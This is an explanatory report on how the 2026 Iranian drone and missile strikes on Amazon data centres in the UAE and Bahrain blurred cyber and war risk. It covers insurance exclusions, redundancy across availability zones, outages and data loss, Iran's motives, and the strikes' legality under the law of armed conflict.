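# Cyber Risk and War Risk for Cloud and AI Infrastructure After the Attacks on Data Centres

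## What cyber risk and war risk mean for a cloud data centre

Cyber risk is the chance of loss from the failure or hostile use of computer systems and data. War risk is the chance of loss from armed conflict, which ordinary insurance usually excludes. A cloud data centre faces both. It belongs to a company that rents out computing over a network, and one building may serve banks, delivery apps and armed forces. The largest of these companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

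In March 2026 Iranian drones hit AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), these were the first documented deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres. Security planners, insurers and lawyers each draw the line between cyber risk and war risk in a different place, so whether such attacks have blurred it depends partly on whose line one means.

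### What a cloud service depends on

Inside a data centre, racks of servers store and process data, and networking equipment connects them to each other and to the outside. The rest of the site keeps those machines running. According to *Insuring AI* (2026) by Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, one large site for AI work can cost more than $20 billion to build, and the chips can double that.

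Electricity is the most common point of failure. Swiss Re cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, in which power problems accounted for 45% of outages. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, and a rack of AI servers can draw more than 100. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a site that loses its cooling must soon switch off its servers or ruin them. Much of the cooling and backup machinery is outdoors, so an attacker can shut down a site without hitting the server halls. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that the loss of some chillers (the refrigeration units) can take a site fully offline.

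A site also needs fibre-optic cable, without which users can't reach even a working server, and staff who can get to the building. *Data centre security*, guidance for owners from Britain's National Protective Security Authority and National Cyber Security Centre (2023), describes how a misconfigured piece of network equipment cut off Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for more than six hours in October 2021. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person to fix it.

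Cloud companies protect themselves against such failures mostly by duplication. AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and physical security. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* lists 123 zones in 39 regions worldwide. The zones in a region are many kilometres apart, but never more than 100, because data must travel between them in a few milliseconds. At that distance, a bank can write each payment to two zones before confirming it, and carry on from one if the other fails.

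The spacing between zones reflects a particular list of disasters. AWS's *Availability Zones*, technical guidance for customers, names failures of utility power and water, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war. Distance protects against a fire or a tornado because each has a limited reach. But an armed force can target two zones on the same night, even if they are 100 km apart, which is a short flight for a long-range drone.

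### Three ways to draw the line

Malware and a drone strike could cause the same two-day outage at a data centre. In both cases, the cooling stops, the operator switches off the servers before they overheat, and a bank that runs its payments only there cannot serve its customers until the third day. In the malware case, a foreign state's hackers get into the cooling controls and shut them down without breaking anything. This is plausible because operators increasingly connect power and cooling controls to the internet, which Swiss Re counts as a new weakness. In the drone case, a foreign state's drone wrecks the chillers.

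Security planners sort incidents by the means of attack, whether or not there is a war. They treat the malware case as a cyber incident for the people who watch the networks, and the drone case as a physical one for the people in charge of guards and fences. The British guidance also separates the two. It lists seven areas of risk: geography and ownership, the perimeter and buildings, the data hall, the "meet-me rooms" where different networks join, people, the supply chain, and cyber, which is backed by a separate agency. The guidance does urge owners to combine physical, personnel and cyber security in a single strategy. But its worst cases for availability are natural hazards, power cuts, hardware faults and floods of junk traffic, and its advice on physical attack is mostly about thieves, spies and saboteurs on the ground.

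Whether an insurer pays can depend on what caused the loss and how the policy wording treats that cause. A property policy pays for physical damage and for the business interruption (the income lost while operations stop) that follows from it. The drone case involves plenty of damage, but the usual war exclusion removes cover because the cause is war. The malware case involves no damage, so property cover is a poor fit for the outage, which is the kind of risk that the title of Wood (2026) calls *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*. Even if the malware had started a fire, the property insurer might well decline the claim. *Cyber and technology exposure*, from the insurance broker Lockton, notes that traditional property policies typically exclude physical damage with a digital cause, and gives the example of hackers who set off a fire at Iranian steel works in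 2022.

That leaves the cyber policy. A widely known model clause is Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, which the trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's of London issued in January 2023. Under this clause "war" means armed conflict involving physical force, whether or not anyone has declared it. A "cyber operation" means the use of a computer system by a state, or at its direction or under its control, to disrupt other systems or to copy, alter or destroy the information in them. The insurer does not pay for losses that arise

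- directly or indirectly from a war;
- from a cyber operation that is part of a war or of the immediate preparation for one;
- from a cyber operation that does major harm to a state's security or defence, or to its functioning through the loss of an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities.

Under this clause, the bank keeps its cover if hackers stop the cooling at one site in peacetime and the country around it carries on much as before, but loses it if they do the same thing as part of a war. A criminal gang acting for itself does not carry out a "cyber operation" in this sense, so a claim can depend on attribution, the finding that a particular state was behind the attack. This clause is only one version of the cyber war exclusion. Sellers reports in *Where is the line between war and cyber attack* that a policyholder lawyer has counted at least 48 variations in the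 market.

Lawyers first ask whether an armed conflict exists. The law of armed conflict, which governs how war may be fought, applies once a conflict arises between states, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war. CyberPeace Institute's *How does the legal and normative ecosystem relate to cyberattacks and operations* quotes this rule from Common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions. A drone strike by one state on another would normally be enough to start such a conflict. Whether malware that damages nothing could do so is disputed.

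Once a conflict exists, lawyers ask what the act does. Treaty law defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, but governments disagree about how that applies to computers. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) finds 24 states that mention attack in their published national positions. It classifies six of them, including Israel, as requiring physical harm or something equivalent. Twelve also count operations that disable a system without damaging it, and the other six have not committed to either view. France holds that an operation is an attack if the target stops providing its service, even if the loss is temporary and reversible. The drone case is therefore an attack under any of these views, while the malware case is an attack for France but not for Israel.

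The duty to protect civilians depends on whether an operation counts as an attack. Anyone planning an attack must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and call the attack off if the harm would be excessive. For an operation that falls short of an attack, the commander has only a looser duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Biggio and Kastelic work through an example close to the two-day outage, in which an armed force plants data-wiping malware in the control system of a power grid that feeds two data centres, one military and one civilian. If the force expects fires, both schools of thought call it an attack. If it expects only deleted data, the stricter school does not, and the force need not weigh the loss of civilian records against the military advantage. Only 11 states have taken a position on whether data is a protected "object". Seven say it is,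 two say it is not, and two want more study.

Planners, insurers and lawyers therefore draw the line between cyber risk and war risk differently. In wartime, planners treat the malware case as a cyber incident, insurers treat it as an excluded war loss, and lawyers have not agreed how to classify it.

### Why the two risks had separate managers

Cyber attacks are common. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 204 "nationally significant" attacks in its 2025 annual review, up from 89 a year earlier. Frequent attacks give defenders practice and insurers a record of losses to price from. The attacker usually works from a distance, and the victim can do much of the defence alone by patching software, watching the network and keeping backups. A company could treat the risk of hacking as a routine business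 expense.

Bombing was once insurable too. In 1915, with German Zeppelins over London, Cuthbert Heath of Lloyd's priced air-raid cover from the number of airships, how often they came, how many bombs each could carry, the area one explosion would damage and how much of London was built up. He multiplied the result by six and sold policies at that rate, according to Moody's RMS (2019), a firm that models catastrophes for insurers. Moody's RMS also reports that after the bombing of cities in Ethiopia and Spain in 1936, Lloyd's and the British Insurance Association agreed that December to exclude war and civil war from the standard terms of fire insurance. The government would not provide the cover instead. The minister Walter Runciman told MPs that no insurance scheme for war damage on land would suit a future war, that rearmament was the best protection against air raids, and that a later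 government could consider such compensation "as may be possible at that time" (Hansard, 1937).

The arrangement made sense because a storm damages one coast, whereas a bombing campaign can ruin a large share of an insurer's customers in one season, in places the attacker chooses. To data-centre companies, the danger also seemed remote, confined to places where few companies would build. Operators could do little about it anyway, since shooting down drones is the state's job. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) describes drones as a recent threat with very few publicly reported incidents, and says aviation law severely limits how owners may respond.

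Even before 2026 this division had weak points. Much hacking was never ordinary crime. In a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that it linked about 75% of them to states. Malware can also cause large losses at many companies at once. The Russian military released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, and it reached companies around the world. Two years later, Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's RMS asked whether cyber insurance had already reached its own 1937.

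### Four questions for the cases

"Has the line blurred?" is too vague to settle, but it breaks down into four questions that real events can answer.

1. Do the same adversaries use both means on the same infrastructure? Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn to expect more cyber and physical attacks on data centres that carry military information. That is a forecast. Evidence would be a state that both hacks and bombs the same kind of target, and stronger evidence would be signs that it timed the two to work together. Hacking and bombing in the same war, by different people for different ends, would count for much less.

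2. Do the same legal rules govern both means? Where malware starts a fire they largely do already. The open part is the shutdown that breaks nothing, and since most states have published no view, their conduct in actual conflicts may tell more than the position papers.

3. Can insurers still tell a cyber loss from a war loss? The wordings have grown more precise, but precision on paper has not had much of a test. Lockton's *Cyber insurance* reports that the broker knew of no claim under a cyber policy that an insurer had denied on the basis of a war exclusion.

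4. Must operators now plan for the two together? Many have tightened physical security. In a survey that AFCOM, a trade association for data-centre managers, describes, 84% of respondents had changed their requirements in the past 12 to 24 months. The commonest changes were more surveillance, stricter vetting of contractors and stronger perimeters, none of which stops a drone. Joint planning matters most where a defence against one danger fails against the other. A live copy of the data in a second zone helps if a bomb destroys the first, but malware that deletes records in one zone can delete them in the copy as well. A disconnected backup in the same building survives the malware and burns with the building.

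## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026 and killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the same day. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. By Monday morning AWS had lost two of its three availability zones in the UAE and one of its three in Bahrain. More strikes, or claims of strikes, followed until July. In September AWS told customers that it could not recover anything they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

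Amazon described the first strikes in some detail but has said little about the later ones. Many of the claims come from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and some have no other support.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirms what | What rests on the IRGC alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and damage a third in Bahrain | Amazon confirms two direct hits and one near miss | That the Bahrain site served the US military |
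| 23 March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region | Amazon, without details | – |
| 1 April | A strike hits a telecoms building in Bahrain that houses AWS equipment | Bahrain confirms a fire at a company it does not name; Amazon later dates the loss of a second zone to April | That the strike disabled part of an "assassination machine" |
| 2 April | Strike on Oracle's data centre in Dubai | No independent assessment at the time | The whole event |
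| 21 July | Cruise missiles hit Amazon's site in Bahrain | Satellite images show heavy damage, but not clearly from this attack | That the missiles destroyed the site |

### The first strikes, 1 and 2 March

The best timeline is AWS's log of public updates on its status page. At about 16:30 local time on 1 March, what AWS called "objects" struck a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. At 05:56 UTC the next morning, AWS began investigating errors in a Bahrain zone. Three minutes later it began investigating new errors in the UAE, where a second zone had gone down.

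RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two analysts at the British defence think tank, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March and the Bahrain strike on the same morning. Both the log and a customer's record contradict this. Snowflake, a data company that runs its service on Amazon's servers, gives the start of the UAE outage as 12:25 UTC (16:25 in the UAE) in its incident notice, *AWS* (2026).

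AWS at first attributed all three failures to a "localized power issue". On the evening of 1 March, about five hours after its first report, it mentioned the objects and the fire at the first site. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after that first report. The two failures of 2 March therefore went unexplained for about 18 hours. During that time, anyone who relied on the status page could not tell whether drones, a failed transformer or hackers tampering with the power controls had caused them.

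AWS later said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that a drone strike near a facility in Bahrain had damaged it. RUSI's analysts think it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites. They point out that Iran had been hitting targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and that its Shahed attack drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre. The pattern of damage also suggests intent, since Amazon's zones are many kilometres apart and stray drones would be unlikely to hit two of them within 18 hours. The near miss in Bahrain is weaker evidence of intent by itself, but Iran said it had aimed at that site too.

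### How a drone strike became an outage

The drones damaged the buildings and cut power inside them. At the first site the impact also caused sparks and a fire, and the fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire. Backup generators let a data centre run without the grid, but they don't help when firefighters need all power to the building turned off. Hours later AWS was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on.

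Firefighting then caused water damage in some places. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reporting that one site lost 14 racks of servers, that fire suppression flooded equipment, and that the cooling failed. Fourteen racks are a small part of a large data centre, so most of the servers may have survived the first hours intact, but in a building without power or cooling that was unsafe to enter.

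This helps explain why AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On 1 March it expected recovery to take "multiple hours". On 2 March it raised the estimate to at least a day, because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with the authorities and make sure its staff would be safe. By 30 April the estimate was several months, and in September AWS gave no date.

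### Why three zones were not enough

A bank might keep three copies of a database, one in each of zones A, B and C, and require responses from two of them for every read or write. When a customer with 100 dirhams pays out 30, the database sends the new balance of 70 to all three copies and confirms the payment once two of them, say A and B, have stored it. A later request for the balance also goes to two copies. Any two must include A or B, so at least one response contains the 70, with a version number that marks it as newer than the 100.

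If a fire disables A, then B and C can still supply two responses, and payments continue. If B fails too, only C is left. Its disks still work, but the rule blocks every read and write.

An engineer could waive the rule, but C may have missed the last payment and still hold the old balance of 100. The software in C also cannot distinguish a destroyed zone from one that is running but cut off. If A and B were still taking payments and C started taking them too, the bank would have two conflicting sets of accounts. So the software stops, and a person has to confirm that A and B are no longer running before restarting from C, possibly without the latest payments.

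With five copies in five zones, the same rule requires three copies to respond, so the system survives the loss of two zones but not three. Adding zones increases the number an attacker must disable, but the attacker can send more drones.

Three zones looked safe because designers treat failures as mostly independent. Suppose each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down on any day. The chance that at least two are down on the same day is then about 3 in a million (three possible pairs, each with a 1 in a million chance), or roughly once in 900 years. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy chooses the targets, because any reason to hit the first zone is also a reason to hit the second.

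Amazon's real systems are more complicated than this database, but its main storage service, S3, failed in the same way. AWS designed S3 to survive the loss of an entire zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. When the second zone went down, customers saw high failure rates when storing and retrieving files. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says that the loss broke standard recovery plans based on several zones. It calls the UAE strikes simultaneous, but the two failures are more than 17 hours apart in AWS's log. On the evening of 1 March, AWS could still say that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected, and that remained true for about 12 hours.

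The third UAE zone still worked but could not take over for the other two. After the first strike, customers waited longer for new servers because so many were moving into the two remaining zones. After the second, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, and the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems were also failing. Companies whose servers in the third zone were still running could continue operating, but those that needed replacements there could not get them.

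### Which services failed, and for how long

Amazon's engineers worked on software workarounds while others dealt with the buildings, and some of the workarounds had an effect within a day. In its updates, AWS reported the following status for its main services in the UAE.

| Service | What customers use it for | 2 March | 3 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EC2 | Renting servers | No new servers anywhere in the region | AWS limits new launches |
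| S3 | Storing files | High failure rates for storing and retrieving | New files work; retrieval of older files still often fails |
| DynamoDB | Databases | Significant errors and delays | Error rates still high |
| Management Console | Controlling everything else | Disrupted, then partly back | Working, with errors on some pages |
| Lambda, Kinesis, CloudWatch, RDS | Running code, streaming data, monitoring, databases | Degraded | Degraded until S3 and DynamoDB recover |

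AWS repaired S3 and DynamoDB first because many of Amazon's other services depend on them. Software fixes alone could not fully recover files that customers had stored before the attack. That also required getting the damaged hardware running again.

People in the Gulf noticed the outage mainly through their banks and apps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the businesses that reported disruption included Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. Some companies recovered quickly by moving their services to another region. Kong, which manages traffic between software systems, had most of its service running again from a new region by the early hours of 3 March, according to its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*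 (2026).

The damage also stayed within the two regions, although the strikes destroyed equipment that no software fix could restore. *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), contrasts the strikes with earlier AWS failures in which faulty software caused outages around the world.

Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. On 3 March AWS stopped posting general updates and switched to private messages for affected customers, and its public log has no entry for either region until 30 April. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a record from the automated outage tracker Pingoru, lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April after 50 days. But on 30 April AWS described the whole Bahrain region as unavailable.

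### Strikes and claims from late March to July

On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) adds that the company would not specify the location or any damage. Chronologies of the war often omit this episode, perhaps because AWS never put it on its status page.

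The 23 March disruption in Bahrain may have been serious. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a networking company's notice to its customers, records problems in another Bahrain zone from 13:07 UTC that day, while the zone disrupted by the first strike was still out. AWS dates the disruption of a second Bahrain zone to April. Both dates could be right if the zone recovered in between, but Amazon has not explained the difference.

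After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC called legitimate targets. According to RUSI, it included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, a CNN article from August, Goldman counts 29 sites on an IRGC list from the early days of the war, probably the same one. On 31 March the IRGC named whole companies as targets. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) reports that it declared 18 American firms military targets, including Apple, Palantir, Tesla and Boeing, and set a deadline of 8 p.m. on 1 April. It urged employees and people living nearby to leave.

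On 1 April an Iranian strike set fire to a building in Bahrain. The country's Interior Ministry confirmed the fire and blamed Iran but did not name the company affected, and Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The *Financial Times* linked the strike to Amazon, reporting that it hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms company, which manages AWS systems there (Business Today, *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, 2026). The evidence of damage to Amazon's operations was thin because it came from one person familiar with the situation (Pattanaik, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). The report became much more credible in September, when AWS confirmed that the region had become unavailable after a second zone was disrupted in April.

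On 2 April the IRGC said that it had struck Oracle's data centre in Dubai, but this claim has had no such support. Al Bawaba noted that no independent assessment of damage or casualties had appeared.

Reports disagree about the date of the April attack on Amazon. Goldman dates it to 30 April and counts the July cruise missile attack as the second in Bahrain. But 30 April is the day AWS updated its status page. When Khaleej Times asked whether the update meant a new incident, an Amazon spokesperson said it referred to the problems from March (*Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). The question was about the UAE, but AWS had posted a similar notice about Bahrain 19 minutes earlier. A ceasefire was also in effect at the time.

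Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai*, reported on 3 April, citing an internal memo, that Amazon expected zones in Bahrain and Dubai to be unavailable for an extended period. The attack on Amazon's equipment in Bahrain therefore happened on 1 April, not 30 April. In further extracts published in Slashdot's post of the same title, Amazon told its teams to shrink their services to the minimum so that customers would have enough capacity to move out.

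The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On 21 July the IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain and destroyed it. Aaj News, in *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026), could not verify the claim and had no comment from Bahrain, the United States or Amazon. Goldman reports the attack as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage to the site, but does not date them, and they may show damage from the April strike.

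Outage records do not help, because little was still running at the Bahrain data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported that the strike did not affect Amazon's services, because the company had moved its customers elsewhere long before.

### What customers lost

On 1 March, AWS told customers in the UAE to use the other zones. After a second zone failed, it told them to use another region, and by the afternoon of 2 March it was recommending regions "ideally in Europe". On 3 March it strongly recommended that all customers with systems in the Middle East move them out. Bahrain, the neighbouring region, would have been a poor alternative because it lost a zone within minutes of the UAE's second failure. Moving abroad isn't always simple, because some countries require certain data to stay within their borders and applications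 respond more slowly to distant users.

The Bahrain region kept running on its remaining zones for about a month, and AWS says most customers left before it became unavailable. They would not have had that time if malware had wiped every copy of their data at once.

*Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, which runs databases on Amazon's servers, says that the company's systems in Bahrain were not running and that customers still there could neither move them nor restore them from backup. The notice offered no way to recover data that existed only in that region.

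On 15 September AWS confirmed that the losses extended beyond one company's databases. In the UAE it could not restore data and systems that customers had kept only in the first zone Iran hit, and it was still trying to recover the other two zones and the services that span the region. In Bahrain it could not restore anything that existed only in that region, because the damage exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand. Customers in Bahrain who had followed the usual advice to spread data across several zones could therefore still lose all of it.

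News reports such as *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) called the loss permanent. AWS says more cautiously that it is "unable to restore access", and that in Bahrain it has exhausted every option. For a customer without a backup, the result is the same. Neither AWS's notices nor the press reports give the amount of data lost or the number of customers who lost it.

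Both regions were still down in the autumn. On 16 September, Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that repairs were continuing with no completion date. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would report on progress "in the coming months". It said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, its status page still listed more than 100 services in each region as disrupted.

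### Why Iran attacked data centres

Iran has given several reasons for the strikes, and they do not fit together well. In March its Fars news agency said the purpose of the Bahrain attack was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon's Bahrain Data Center Targeted By Iran For US Military Support*. The IRGC also said it chose the site because AWS hosted US military work there, which implies that it already knew the site's role. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

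In late March the IRGC accused American technology firms of helping the United States and Israel attack Iranian officials. It said the 1 April strike had disabled part of the "assassination machine". In July it described the missile attack as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhoveyn, according to Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). Goldman cites a Telegram post that gave Amazon's work for US military intelligence as the reason.

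RUSI's analysts suggest three motives of their own and think Iran may have had more than one. The first is to impose costs. Gulf states have spent heavily to attract technology companies, relying partly on a reputation for peace and neutrality that a burning data centre damages. Attacks also use up expensive air-defence missiles. RUSI notes that a strike on any foreign company's data centre could frighten investors, including one on the sites that Chinese firms such as Alibaba have in the region. But hitting American technology companies also puts pressure on President Trump, because they drive much of the growth in the US stock market. The IRGC's target lists fit this explanation, since all the companies that reports name from them are American.

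The second motive RUSI considers is to weaken the enemy's military capability, or to learn about it. Amazon holds part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and has long-term contracts with Israel's armed forces. But cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building, and they can move work between regions. RUSI therefore thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either military used these sites, and believes Iran would have had little confidence that the strikes would do military damage. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data. Fars's statement suggests that Iran wanted to find out what the sites did. But to learn anything, it would have needed to see some military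 function disrupted afterwards, and the publicly known failures were at banks and delivery apps.

The third motive is disruption for its own sake. When people cannot pay or order food, the war affects them even if no bomb falls nearby, and Iran shows that it can do harm. There is plenty of evidence that the March strikes had this effect, but that does not prove Iran intended it. Disruption also does not explain July, when the IRGC claimed to have fired cruise missiles at a site that had been out of service for months. Hitting it would not have interrupted payments, but it would have raised the cost of rebuilding and warned Amazon against coming back. Of RUSI's three motives, imposing costs fits the whole series best.

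## Whether the strikes on Amazon's data centres were lawful

Iran said that Amazon's data centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, which can make a data centre a lawful target. If Iran struck them only to make the war expensive for American companies and their Gulf hosts, the strikes were illegal. Their legality therefore depends on what the buildings did, what Iran knew about them, and how much harm to civilians it should have expected. Very little of this is public, so commentators who apply the same rules have reached different conclusions.

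### The rules that bind Iran

The main written rules on what armed forces may attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, the United States and Israel are not parties to it, but all three are still bound by customary law, meaning the rules that states follow because they regard them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has set out these rules in a study, and the Pentagon accepts the core ones on targeting in its *Law of War Manual*.

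CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, reports that the ICRC regards the definition of a lawful target as customary law in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The entry also states that the law of armed conflict covers cyber operations as well as physical ones. Iran would therefore have had to meet the same test if it had used malware to set fire to Amazon's buildings.

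The rules apply only in an armed conflict. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt (Just Security, March 2026), is the fullest legal analysis of the first strikes. They argue that Iran started armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain when it bombed targets there other than American bases. Attacks on the bases alone would have raised the harder question of when a state may fight its enemy on neutral territory.

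Whether the strikes were lawful does not depend on who started the wider war. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the conflict describes the US and Israeli attack on Iran as illegal, but it applies the same targeting rules to Iran as to its enemies.

### When a data centre becomes a military objective

Article 52(2) of the Protocol defines a military objective. An object qualifies only if it passes both parts of the test:

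1. Through its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising all or part of it offers a definite military advantage, in the circumstances at the time.

Anything else is a civilian object, which no one may attack. There is no middle category for "dual-use" or "critical" infrastructure.

A warship is a military objective by nature, and a data centre inside an army base might qualify by location. An ordinary commercial data centre would have to qualify by use or purpose. "Use" means what the building does now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer in Just Security, Schmitt explains that purpose requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen. It is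 not enough that an army could use the building.

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. Klonowska and Schmitt would count a data centre that stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not one that only holds personnel records for civilian government staff with no military role, such as US Army Corps of Engineers park rangers. For cases in between, authorities differ on how close the link must be. The Pentagon's manual does not require a "direct" or "proximate" contribution, while a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, wants a proximate link between the object and the fighting.

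The military link must be to the specific building attacked. Amazon's share of the Pentagon's cloud contract does not make every Amazon data centre a lawful target, and Schmitt insists that attackers must judge each object separately, not a whole sector or network. The IRGC's announcement that 18 American companies were military targets therefore had no legal effect. At most, it is evidence that Iran was choosing targets by their owner when it should have considered what each site did.

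Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, read "purpose" more broadly than Schmitt does. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), they argue that a data centre can qualify as a military objective before any army has used it. They say a contract for the military use of its equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intentions, and servers with unusually high processing power might qualify because of what they can do. That would put large AI data centres at greater risk than ordinary ones. Alcala and Nasu add that no data centre should count as a target merely because it belongs to such a category.

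Even the broader reading depends on facts about the equipment in the Gulf, and none are public. Klonowska and Schmitt note that the United States requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country, unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official authorises an exception. They know of no exception for the Gulf. But armed forces prefer to have computing close to the fighting, because signals take time to travel. If any military did use these sites, Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely ran AI there than stored data.

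The second part of the test requires a military advantage. Schmitt rules out economic, political and psychological gains, along with general pressure on the enemy to give up. He acknowledges that an international commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia made this less clear when it described effective pressure to end a war as an evident military advantage. If a court followed the commission, Iran could argue that frightening investors brought it such an advantage. But Iran would still have to show that the data centre contributed to military action, and economic harm cannot show that.

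Iran might also try to invoke the United States' claim that it has a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil facilities whose exports fund it. Most states reject this claim. It would also apply poorly here, because income from renting out servers goes to Amazon and not to an enemy's treasury.

### Doubt, and the duty to check first

An attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. Klonowska and Schmitt call this the prevailing view and cite the Pentagon's manual in support. The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target before attacking, as Anne-Marie Buzatu emphasises in *Bombing Clouds* (2026), an analysis for the ICT4Peace Foundation.

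Iran's explanation of the Bahrain attack makes the attack harder to defend legally. If the aim was "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting the enemy, Iran did not know their role when it attacked, and it needed that information before it could lawfully strike them.

The wording of the statement matters, however. The Intercept reports the same statement from Iranian state television but gives the aim as to "highlight" the role of the centres. On that wording, Iran was claiming to know their role already and to have had a lawful target, though it offered no evidence.

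The law does not require an attacker to be certain that a target is military. Klonowska and Schmitt describe doubt as a continuum, on which a commander must consider the value of the target, the chance of success, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong. A commander could reasonably treat a data centre as military if intelligence officers had intercepted drone video on its way there from an enemy air unit, and a second source had confirmed that analysts use the servers there. It would not be reasonable to do so knowing only that the building belongs to Amazon and that Amazon works for the Pentagon.

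Better evidence is hard to get, because cloud companies move work between data centres and do not publish what runs where. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that run it. Buzatu rejects treating every shared data centre as military, because that would ignore the presumption of civilian status, but also rejects treating them all as civilian, because some do help armed forces.

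In *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (2026), Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, calls for an international legal framework to protect data centres and seabed cables. The law already forbids attacks on data centres that have only civilian users, but outsiders can rarely tell which ones those are.

The presumption of civilian status is the biggest legal problem for Iran. If RUSI's analysts are right that Iran very probably did not know whether either military used the sites, it had to treat the buildings as civilian, and the attacks were unlawful whatever was on the servers. Klonowska and Schmitt classify an attack launched without sufficient certainty about the target as indiscriminate.

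### When an army and a hospital share a building

If Iran did have good evidence of military use, the fact that the sites also served banks and delivery apps would not have protected them. On the dominant view, military use of any part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. This rule applies to each physical structure separately, so if an army uses one of four separate buildings on a campus, the other three remain civilian.

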